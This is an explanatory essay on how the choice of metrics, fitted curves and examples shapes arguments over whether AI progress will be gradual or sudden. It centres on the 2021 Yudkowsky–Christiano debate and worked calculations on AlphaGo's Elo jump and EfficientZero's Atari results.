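# Metric choice and post hoc smoothness in arguments about AI progress

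## What does a reader need to know to follow the dispute?

Post hoc metric choice means picking a measure of progress after seeing the results it is supposed to explain or predict. This matters in AI forecasting because much of the case for gradualism, the view that AI's abilities and effects will grow without large jumps, rests on graphs. Forecasters plot past scores, see that they lie near a smooth line, and extend the line. This is reasonable unless someone looked through many possible measures and kept one that happened to come out smooth. The argument over whether gradualists have done this goes back mainly to written conversations between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in the autumn of 2021, with Ajeya Cotra joining for part of them.

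### The people and the conversations

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had already debated the same question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought the decisive part might take anything from hours to a few years.

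By 2021 Christiano was the leading gradualist. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* had set out his position. He led research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He has since advised the US government on testing AI models, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where she had written a long forecast of when very powerful AI might arrive. She now assesses risks from advanced AI at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

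The discussion took place on a Discord server. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky typed a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and that evening the two argued live until after midnight. Cotra joined on 20 September. A wider group discussed technology forecasting until early October, and Yudkowsky and Christiano finished their own exchange in November. MIRI published the logs, almost unedited, as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. In them, people reply to the message before last and sometimes revise an estimate an hour after giving it, so a single quoted line is weak evidence of anyone's settled view.

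### What they disagreed about

The dispute is about whether AI will go from weak to overwhelming in small steps or in a jump. *Takeoff* is the field's term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Christiano expected a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, with investment and economic effects growing throughout. He put this as a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

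Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about its usual rate while researchers built strange prototypes of modest commercial importance. One of these would cross a threshold, as a nuclear pile does when it goes critical, and very quickly gain abilities that could save or destroy the world.

Christiano's "gradual" takeoff would still involve much faster economic growth than today's. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), while a doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano also told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast takeoff instead at about one in three.

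Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that weaker systems would come before the decisive one, but disagreed about whether those systems would have weaker versions of the same effects. Yudkowsky pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical and yet did very little. Christiano thought important technologies seldom work that way, because by the time something is valuable, many people are already being paid to build a slightly worse version.

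Much planning depends on whether AI progress comes in small steps or a jump. Alexander explains that if the steps are small, people can test systems a little below human level and governments have time to react. If there is a jump, whoever builds the first very powerful system needs the safety work finished beforehand, without trial and error.

### Metrics, benchmarks and trend lines

A *metric* is a rule that turns the performance of an AI system into a number. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. For example, a set of 500 mathematics problems with its marking scheme is a benchmark, and the percentage of the problems that a model answers correctly is a metric.

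Any activity can be measured by many metrics. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, uses the cotton gin as an example. One could measure the cotton a machine gins per minute in a laboratory, the cotton each worker gins per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injured workers. A new gin might greatly change one of these numbers and barely affect another.

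A *trend line* is a curve fitted to past values of a metric and often extended into the future. Many trend lines in AI use a *logarithmic scale*, on which equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, and about half of that rise comes in the tenth year. On an ordinary scale, its curve stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, it is a straight line. Both graphs are accurate, but only the ordinary scale makes the tenth year stand out.

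Two metrics come up again and again in the dispute. One is for language models. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its *loss* on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, which is the uncertainty of a guess among four equally likely options. Lower is better on both measures. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the two carry the same information. Halving perplexity always lowers loss by about 0.69, whether from 20 to 10 or from 10 to 5. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate loss to a model's size, data and computing power.

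The other metric comes from chess. An *Elo rating* places players on a scale where the difference *d* between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 200 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. Because only rating differences count, a program that climbs from 1000 to 1200 has made the same progress on this scale as one that climbs from 2800 to 3000. The scale becomes less trustworthy at the top, where a handful of programs far above any human play mostly each other. Yudkowsky wondered in 2021 whether Elo still measured the same thing there, and Christiano agreed that this was a serious problem.

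### How large is a jump?

"Jump" is a vague term, but forecasters can measure the size of one. A *discontinuity* is progress well above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its size is the difference between the new value and the last one, divided by the earlier yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed.

Suppose a benchmark score has risen by an average of 3 points a year and stands at 40. One year later a new system scores 76. The 36-point gain would have taken 12 years at the old rate but took one, so the discontinuity is 11 years. Another analyst notices that the score rose by 9 points in each of the two years before the jump and takes that as the trend. At that rate the gain would have taken four years, so the discontinuity is three years.

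That freedom exists in real cases too. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. In the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876, the researchers found eleven moderate discontinuities when they assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when they fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The group therefore uses a separate label, "robust", for jumps away from a trend that was already clear.

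Of 38 technology trends, 20 contained at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump that large. The largest one that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies, in 2007, was worth a little over five years.

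When a metric first rises from zero, there is no earlier rate to divide by, so the method gives an infinite discontinuity. AI Impacts excludes these cases as common and mostly uninteresting, arguing that anything important would also show up in some broader metric that people were already improving. That may not hold for AI, since many AI benchmarks begin with years of scores at or near zero.

### Smooth, slow and predictable

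A curve is smooth if it has no jumps, slow if the change takes a long time by the calendar, and predictable if someone could have drawn the next stretch in advance. People in this debate often confuse these properties, and the terms they use add to the confusion. Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", although his essay argued that it meant AI would have a large impact *sooner*. Yudkowsky thought this framing disingenuous, because people who held the view also tended to expect the most powerful AI later. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that readers hear "slow" and assume they have plenty of time. A smooth takeoff could easily be the quicker one, since each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on.

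Smooth progress in AI can still be fast. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) adds that the transition could take less than a year without any discontinuity. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates Davidson's model with Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though every point on it is close in height to the points beside it. Smooth progress can also be unpredictable, if nobody can say when it will begin or how fast it will be.

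The speed of sending a message across the Atlantic changed slowly overall, but neither smoothly nor predictably. AI Impacts counts three enormous jumps in nearly four centuries: Columbus's second voyage in 1493 and the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866. The first cable equaled more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and no one extrapolating from the speed of ships would have predicted it.

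A change can be predictable without being smooth. When a new bridge opens, the time it takes to cross the river drops from an hour to two minutes, and everyone has known the opening date for years.

Even careful treatments sometimes confuse continuity with predictability. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* separates speed from continuity and illustrates all four combinations, but it describes continuity as a measure of "surprise", which depends on prediction. A comment under the essay on "slow" takeoff distinguishes the two, arguing that AI might advance through many small innovations, with no large step, and still not follow a trend that one could extend, because the rate of innovation or of spending varies so much.

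Smoothness also depends on the timescale. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, so one can call its growth continuous. *Modelling Continuous Progress* points out that one can just as well call it discontinuous, since the Industrial Revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia. A person living in 1700 would have had little use for the hyperbola, even if it was the right curve, because nobody had yet drawn it. Yudkowsky similarly objects that finding a smooth metric in hindsight does not show that anyone could have used it to predict what came next.

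## What did Yudkowsky say was wrong with smooth trend lines?

Yudkowsky criticized smooth trend lines in scattered remarks between September and November 2021, often while arguing about something else. These remarks amount to five objections. Three are about honest method, because people choose the metric, the curve or the examples after they know how things turned out. The other two are about relevance and would apply even if everyone had chosen in advance. He argued that the smooth quantity has no known connection to the abilities that matter, and that nobody knows how to measure progress in AI as a whole.

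### Choosing the metric afterwards

Yudkowsky's complaint about metrics arose on 21 September, when he, Christiano and Cotra were discussing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano measured the progress of Go programs in "stones", a unit based on the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before the game. Yudkowsky thought Elo was the obvious metric. He worried that someone had tried out units on the past record until they found "a hindsightful metric that made things look predictable again".

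This is a reasonable worry. Suppose that after a sudden advance, each metric has a 30% chance of looking smooth, and an analyst tries ten unrelated metrics. The chance that at least one looks smooth is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Metrics of the same activity usually move together, so the real figure would be lower, but readers still learn very little if the analyst reports only the smooth one.

A metric found afterwards can also be real and still have been useless at the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an invented example in which an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Researchers later identify the right metric and find that its growth rate never changed.

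Yudkowsky had made the general point a week earlier, in his commentary on Christiano's essay. He guaranteed that whatever form a fast takeoff took, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to the last one. His example was again AlphaGo. AI researchers already used most of its technical ingredients, so by that measure very little of it was new. But he thought it broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

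The objection holds if other metrics looked just as reasonable beforehand, those metrics would have shown a jump, and the gradualist chose the smooth one only after seeing the result. It did not hold for Christiano's use of stones as a metric. He explained that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points (DeepMind's conversion was 230), and Yudkowsky accepted this at once. Christiano added that the Go graph he had posted dated from 2014, before AlphaGo had played anyone of note.

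The graph's age proves that the metric existed beforehand, but not that anyone had picked it out as the one to trust. Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano had said at the time that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. He said that such a prediction would be impressive and would persuade him that AI was more regular than he had experienced it to be. Christiano offered to search his old comments.

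Christiano gave a better answer in November, in the comments under the published transcript. He argued that if some measure always turns out to have been continuous, but nobody can tell in advance which, then Yudkowsky should expect many of the plausible measures to jump. A gradualist would give each of them a higher chance of staying smooth. The two views therefore imply different forecasts for many quantities that anyone can list today. Christiano thought Yudkowsky could avoid this only by saying that he could not even think of the measures that might later look smooth, which seemed absurd to Christiano.

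### Fitting the curve afterwards

People who agree on a metric still have to choose which curve to fit to it, and Yudkowsky concluded that "trend lines permit anything". He imagined that he had been right about a sudden catastrophe and that a few people had survived it. One of the survivors would draw a hyperbola on some chart, fit it to data that included the last three years, and say that everything had gone according to trend.

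A hyperbola is a good example. The curve y = 100 / (10 − t), where t is the year, goes to infinity in year 10. Its value is 10 in year 0, 20 in year 5 and 100 in year 9. An analyst in year 5 sees that the quantity has doubled in five years, which is about 15% growth a year, and predicts about 35 for year 9. The actual value is almost three times as high. Afterwards, the analyst can fit a hyperbola that passes through every point.

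A careful analyst with data this clean could have worked out T as early as year 5, because the growth rate was already rising. Real data are noisy, and small errors in the early points can move the estimate of T by years. AI Impacts' figures for Royal Navy ships show how much can depend on the choice of curve.

Christiano's 2018 essay already described his view as compatible with "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth", so he did not invent the hyperbola after the fact. In September 2021 he gave more detail about one simplified model, in which AI systems take over AI research from people outright. The output of AI would double about once a year until the takeover, then in six months, then in three. If the doubling times keep halving, those after the takeover add up to only one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months). The sequence describes much of the curve's shape but doesn't give the date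 when the takeover starts, which a survivor could fill in afterwards.

The way to test a fitted curve is to refit it without the last few years of data and see whether it predicts them. Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against curves that fail this test. Christiano replied that trend extrapolation does extraordinarily well compared with other forecasting methods, and that he would love to make predictions in advance to rule out hindsight.

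Yudkowsky agreed that extrapolation can work. He had seen people use it well on solar power and computer chips, and he would not necessarily predict a break in a trend that had already held for two years in a dataset. But he distrusted using such a curve to predict something else, such as the date of human-level AI.

Yudkowsky also saw that if his own forecasts came true, they could be presented afterward as smooth trends. He predicted that AI would go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it in less and less time, as he thought had happened with Go compared to chess. If someone collected the data and found that the times were indeed getting shorter, Christiano could draw a line through them and predict that they would keep shrinking.

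### Picking the examples

Yudkowsky also suspected that the examples had been selected for their smoothness. He said people who like smooth graphs can go and find industries where some performance metric happens to be smooth. He thought *Takeoff Speeds* dismissed each historical jump as unlike AI, while implicitly assuming that AI was like a competitive manufacturing industry, where many small innovations add up to steady yearly gains.

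Christiano denied that anyone had handpicked the smooth cases. He said that he and others had looked at all the examples they could find, and that almost none resembled what Yudkowsky expected of AI. He asked Yudkowsky for an example that did, other than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first airplane. Christiano answered that airplanes had to get much better before they were important, and that an airplane industry already existed by then.

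Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano would like to write off the atomic bomb as well. He said there was surely some graph on which even the bomb looked like business as usual, especially if it plotted destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry instead of destruction per bomb. Christiano gave rough figures for such a graph. The Manhattan Project had taken years and, by his estimate, tens of billions of dollars. After a few more years and tens of billions more, he said, nuclear weapons would be a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an insane one. Both metrics are legitimate, since a finance ministry would have reason to care about destruction per dollar and a city under attack about destruction per bomb.

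Showing that the smooth examples are unrepresentative requires a rule for choosing cases that does not depend on how they turned out. AI Impacts' survey comes closest to this in the debate, and it helps neither side much. It found jumps in about half of its trends, which counts against the view that jumps are very rare. But the researchers were looking for jumps, and a jump in some metric is less significant than the sudden effect on the world that Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to find.

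Christiano also had a reason for preferring some cases to others. He thinks big jumps happen mostly where few people are working, and become rare once a technology is important enough to attract many people. His examples are therefore only as good as that reason, though this is different from handpicking. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that technical advances very often come from areas with little investment, even inside a big field. His example was the Wright brothers, who accounted for a tiny part of all spending on ways to travel. The dispute then depends on whether many people will be doing the work that leads to the most powerful AI, and graphs of other industries cannot settle that.

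People can pick examples of jumps as easily as examples of smooth lines. Scott Alexander describes much of the debate as "reference class tennis", in which people trade analogies and can get any result they like. Yudkowsky's favorites were Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, AlphaGo and the evolution of humans from apes. Christiano's were the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, ships and world output.

Yudkowsky himself provided a clear example of the problem. When he and Christiano resumed their argument on 3 November, Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a new system for learning video games, as something that might flatly refute Christiano's view. The advance looked smaller once people examined it. Yudkowsky later admitted that he had rushed in without considering the "winner's curse of exciting news", meaning that someone who watches for dramatic results will mostly notice those that their authors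 have presented most dramatically. Christiano said that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and even more that looked like evidence against it, and that he wanted predictions in advance partly to correct his own hindsight.

### Smooth lines about the wrong thing

Someone who named a metric years in advance, and also said what curve it should follow, would avoid the complaints about method. Christiano had already named one, world output, in his 2018 forecast. Yudkowsky said world GDP was among the smoothest metrics he knew and seemed "convergent rather than handpicked", meaning that different people would arrive at it independently.

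Yudkowsky still thought we could learn nothing useful about AI from GDP's smooth trend. He argued that GDP is smooth because it adds up a vast number of activities, with so many bottlenecks between them that a leap in one hardly moves the total. This was a major reason he expected GDP to stay on trend until AI could bypass the human economy altogether.

Yudkowsky made the complaint in general terms in November 2021, in the comments on his first conversation with Christiano. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, had asked what anyone could learn from a falling perplexity about what a language model would be able to do. Yudkowsky responded by asking whether gradualists were playing a shell game, the street swindle in which a pea ends up under a different shell from the one the victim is watching.

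According to Yudkowsky, the visible abilities of AI systems do "weird jumpy things", and someone then points out that an underlying quantity, such as perplexity, was smooth all along. The trick, as he described it, is to treat that smoothness as a reason to expect visible abilities to change gradually too: "the shells are swapped and we're told to expect gradualist AGI surface stuff". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

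Extending a smooth trend line predicts when the metric will reach a particular value. To predict an ability, forecasters also have to know the value at which it appears, which requires knowing how the ability depends on the metric. Chess forecasters knew this because human champions have Elo ratings too. They could draw a horizontal line at the champion's rating and see roughly when the programs would cross it. In 2021, nobody knew what perplexity a language model would have to reach before it could break into a bank's computers.

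The function can also be very steep. Yudkowsky's example was the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and runs for 10,000 generations, about 45 are left with a factor of 0.999, and about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. A graph of the factor would show a rise of only 0.2% between the two cases.

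In the same comment, Yudkowsky conceded that the smooth lines contain information. Someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets, he wrote, could have used the lines to predict all the important jumps. We haven't, so we don't know where on the lines the jumps are. His objection is therefore narrower than "shell game" suggests. People learn more about *g* with every model they study, at least for abilities that have already appeared, but the abilities that worry Yudkowsky most are ones that no system has shown yet.

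So the objection succeeds if *g* is unknown or very steep in the range that matters, and if no smooth metric is closer to the abilities themselves. Christiano disputed the second condition. He called the argument "totally bogus", because he was happy to use gradualist methods to predict which jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it, and how it would score on any existing benchmark. If Yudkowsky thought that money and benchmarks missed the point, Christiano said, he could propose something else to measure, and if he couldn't, Christiano would be skeptical. Yudkowsky replied that we want to know about milestones, which are often hard to define even afterwards. Many people had found GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shockingly better than its predecessor, but he could not see how to express this as a bet.

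Matthew Barnett, another commenter, found it a bit suspicious that the smooth quantity was easy to measure while the jumpy one was not. He allowed that impressions can be hard to put into numbers, but argued that a jump that disappears whenever someone tries to measure it may have existed only in the observer's mind. Edouard Harris answered that some of the jumpy abilities are easy to measure, such as arithmetic, which has benchmarks. That seems right, and it limits Barnett's suspicion to vaguer claims that a model suddenly "gets it".

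### No agreed measure of progress

Yudkowsky made his last objection late in the evening of 14 September, when Christiano asked whether he agreed that one could measure how fast AI researchers were improving their systems. "Obviously not", Yudkowsky replied. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He added that he had a rough feeling that it had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but that if a stern skeptic asked him *what* had gone faster, he would have to say he didn't know.

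Christiano suggested two measures and predicted that Yudkowsky would like neither. The first was the computing power needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. A week later he gave an example from image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard had been halving in a little over a year. The second was how quickly output quality or revenue rose when resources were held fixed. Yudkowsky said that the first would be cool to measure but had no obvious bearing on anything important.

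By November Yudkowsky was using a very similar measure. To judge EfficientZero, he wanted to know how many times more data or computing power the previous best system would have needed to perform as well. He said that percentage changes in a score were meaningless for this, just as percentage drops in loss didn't really show how far GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-2. Christiano agreed that the amount of data was the natural unit, so the two could find a Y-axis for a single task without much trouble.

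The difficulty is in combining tasks. On the first evening, Christiano said that the hard part might be to aggregate them "into a measure you actually care about", and Yudkowsky mostly agreed. Any such measure needs weights, and people who disagree about which abilities are dangerous or valuable will disagree about the weights. The objection holds as long as they have no way to settle the weights in advance.

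If this argument does succeed, it also weakens Yudkowsky's own position. Someone who says that AI progress has no Y-axis cannot also say that AI progress as a whole has been jumpy, and he had repeatedly said that recent history had surprised people who thought like Christiano. Christiano pressed him on this. If the two views made the same predictions about everything anyone could check, neither had a better record.

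Christiano proposed estimating how long each AI system would take to "foom" without human help. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself, very fast, to far beyond human ability. He thought that the estimates would make "a nice graph", with the time perhaps halving every year. This measure was clearly relevant and would have satisfied both him and Yudkowsky, but there was nothing to plot, because all three participants agreed that GPT-3 would never foom on its own. Cotra suggested that the two men really disagreed about the first finite number. All three expected the time to fall from infinity at some point, but Yudkowsky expected it to be short as soon as it became finite, while Christiano expected it to start long and then shrink. Christiano said that this was probably their main disagreement.

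## Did AlphaGo and EfficientZero break the trend?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over figures in two cases, the board game Go and a set of Atari video games. Christiano's own final estimate put Go programs roughly ten years ahead of the earlier trend. For Atari, they agreed on what to count but disagreed about whether the result was surprising.

### The trend in Go before AlphaGo

The earlier trend comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which Katja Grace wrote as a visiting researcher at MIRI. She combined programmers' estimates, prize matches against young human players and ratings from KGS, an online Go server. She found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware could account for around half of the improvement.

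Christiano dated his Go graph to 2014, but the report he linked to came out on 2 August 2013 (MIRI, 2013). That was more than two years before AlphaGo beat a professional player, so nobody fitted this trend to AlphaGo's results.

The data are rough, though. David Fotland, a Go programmer who supplied some of the estimates, warned Grace that the figures from before programs played on KGS were poor. In the prize matches, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and did not change at all over another three. The last stretch is better measured. Zen, one of the strongest programs, gained close to one dan a year on KGS between 2009 and 2013. (Dan are the ranks of strong players, and neighboring amateur ranks are about one stone apart.)

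### Christiano's calculation

On 21 September 2021, Christiano compared Go programs with the earlier trend, measuring their strength in stones. The best programs had reached four or five amateur dan in 2012. Christiano estimated that the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, was four or five stones stronger, which put it roughly on trend. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned only by playing itself, then added about eight more stones. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, the name of a later program that also plays chess.) That put Go seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of those stones to greater computing power and suggested a lead of "maybe" six years. After allowing for flaws in DeepMind's ratings, he settled on five years.

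Two and a half hours later he redid the sum in Elo points. He took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year, and read DeepMind's results as putting AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used during play, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences at the top. This left seven to nine years. In a later note, he said his best guess was ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also admitted that he had understated how much of the gain came before the match with Lee Sedol.

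The estimate doubled within one conversation, although both men were looking at the same published results. The difference matters because AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity is ten years.

### Stones, handicaps and ratings

Yudkowsky identified a real problem when he complained about stones and asked what a chess graph would look like measured in pawn handicaps. If a handicap stone is worth more Elo points to strong players than to weak ones, a given Elo gain amounts to fewer stones near the top, so a graph in stones would make AlphaGo's jump look smaller than it does in Elo.

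DeepMind's tournament suggests that this does happen. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports the ratings of three older programs with and without four handicap stones, which under the tournament's rules amounted to three free moves. Pachi, the weakest, gained 458 points from the handicap, or about 153 per free move. Zen gained 525 (175 per move) and Crazy Stone gained 597 (199 per move). Three programs are too few to establish a rule, but the differences run in the direction Yudkowsky was worried about. Christiano avoids the problem by using a fixed conversion of 230 points.

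It also makes the claim that AlphaGo Zero gained eight stones on AlphaGo somewhat less strange. The claim greatly surprised Yudkowsky because he could believe that even a perfect player would lose to Lee Sedol after giving him nine handicap stones. In Christiano's units, eight stones is a rating difference of 1,840 points.

The ratings have weaknesses too. AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs, and such one-sided results give only a rough estimate of the rating gap. Comparisons between versions of AlphaGo are more reliable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rated AlphaGo Zero 327 points above the version called Master. In a separate match, Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, which implies a gap of about 363 points.

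### Which program is the baseline?

Christiano's 3,200 points also depend on the older program he started from. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 in DeepMind's first tournament, 3,256 points lower, so it is probably what Christiano called "the 2012 system". But Silver and colleagues tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If we count from 2015, the 16 years of progress took about two years instead of five, and the lead before any corrections grows from 11 years to 14.

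The later date changes how we should judge the first AlphaGo even more. It was about 1,200 points stronger than a rival program of the same year, a gain that would have taken six years at the old rate. Christiano had thought it was roughly on schedule.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone (2015) | Years of progress at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6 |
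| AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,929 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 16 |

Christiano could reply that Go programs had fallen behind their own trend. If they were at four or five dan in 2012, they should have reached seven or eight by 2015, but Crazy Stone's best rank on KGS was six. Part of AlphaGo's jump would then be a return to the trend. Measuring the jump from the trend line rather than from the best existing program is a judgment call, and here it changes the answer by a year or two. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend under either choice.

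People who extended the trend before AlphaGo got very different dates. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita expected programs to pass the best humans in four years, which was almost right. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from a rate of one dan a year and thought beating the world champion might take about a decade. To get a date from the rate, a forecaster also has to estimate how many stones separate the best program from the champion, and amateur ranks are a poor guide to that because professional ranks are much closer together.

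### Changing the horizontal axis

So far the horizontal axis has been calendar time. Christiano's hardware corrections introduce another, computing power, and the size of the jump depends heavily on how one uses it.

Running on a single graphics chip with two seconds a move, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or a little over a year of progress. Its rating rose to 2,890 with eight chips and 3,168 with 280. Much of the first AlphaGo's lead therefore came from running on more hardware than its rivals. AlphaGo Zero won with less hardware than its opponent. Running on four of Google's specialized AI chips, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, which ran on 48, by 100 games to 0. Plotting strength against the computing power used in play makes the first AlphaGo look less like a break in the trend and AlphaGo Zero more like one.

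Isolating software progress requires removing hardware's contribution from both the old trend and the jump. Grace estimated that hardware gave about half the yearly gain, which leaves about 100 points a year for software. If hardware contributed three of AlphaGo Zero's stones, or 690 points, the remaining 2,510 points would be 25 years of software progress at the old rate, made in five years, a lead of 20 years. Correcting for hardware can therefore make the jump larger relative to the trend.

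Chess offers a smaller example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that progress on the Swedish rating list was regular except for a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. As Grace had noticed, the list's keepers switched to faster computers that year, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so the new computers alone could explain more than two of the four years.

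None of these figures includes the computing power used in training. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the amount used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups wrote most earlier Go programs. The jump might be much smaller on a plot of playing strength against money spent, but Grace had little data on what went into the programs, so there is no earlier spending trend to compare with.

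AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly within a single training run. It started with random moves, and after 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A graph of its strength against hours of training would fit a gradualist view, but it would have given people only a day and a half of warning.

An analyst who switches the horizontal axis from years to dollars after seeing AlphaGo is using the same freedom as one who switches metrics. The right axis depends on the question. A laboratory deciding whether to buy more chips needs to see progress plotted against computing power, while a government estimating how much time it has needs to see progress plotted against time. Converting the first graph into the second requires a forecast of spending, and nothing in the Go trend of 2013 indicated that Google was about to invest in the game.

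### EfficientZero and the Atari games

EfficientZero, the system that Yudkowsky raised in November 2021, learned to play Atari games from very little practice. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) reports its results on the Atari 100k benchmark, a set of 26 games. A system can practice each game for up to 100,000 actions, which is 400,000 video frames or about two hours of play. Its score in each game is then scaled so that random play is 0 and a human who has also practiced for two hours is 1.

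EfficientZero averaged 1.94 on this scale, with a median of 1.09, compared with 0.70 and 0.42 for SPR, the previous best system. In the first version of the paper, Ye and colleagues described the improvement as 170% in the mean and 180% in the median. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher in the discussion, first read this as 1.7 and 1.8 times the old scores, then realized it meant 2.7 and 2.8 times. The revised figures are close, at 2.8 times for the mean and 2.6 times for the median.

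The ratio of means depends heavily on one game, Breakout, where EfficientZero scored more than 14 times the human level. Without Breakout, EfficientZero's average falls to about 1.45 times the human level, while SPR's hardly changes, and the ratio drops from 2.8 to 2.0. SPR scored higher than EfficientZero in nine of the 26 games.

Christiano and Yudkowsky preferred to use the amount of data as the unit, which here means frames of video. Gwern guessed that an efficient version of MuZero, the DeepMind system on which EfficientZero was based, would have needed about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. Shah pointed out that this ratio is hard to measure because Atari systems often stop improving after a while. If the older system levels off below the newer one's score, no number of frames is enough and the ratio is infinite.

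The ratio also depends on which older system is used for comparison. DQN, a much earlier DeepMind program, reached a similar level (a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96) after 200 million frames, so EfficientZero needed 500 times less data. But nobody had designed DQN to learn quickly, and much of that gain may have come from people starting to work on the problem. Ye and colleagues mention, for example, that after one group introduced the two-hour test along with a new method, others got comparable results by retuning an older method.

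### Why counting frames did not settle it

After agreeing on the unit, Christiano asked what the earlier trend was. He guessed that MuZero had needed half as much data as the previous year's best system, which had needed perhaps a quarter as much as its predecessor. With EfficientZero, the yearly improvements would then be factors of 4, 2 and 4. He said another factor of four was not "mindblowing" after that record.

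The sequence consists of three rough guesses, the last two of which depend on the baseline, so it cannot show whether EfficientZero broke the trend. Christiano soon confirmed that SPR, not MuZero, had held the record in late 2020. If SPR was 1.5 times as efficient as MuZero, the yearly gains would be 4, 3 and about 2.7, and EfficientZero would look like the smallest step. But Christiano also suspected that the true gain over MuZero was more than fourfold, which would make the last step stand out again.

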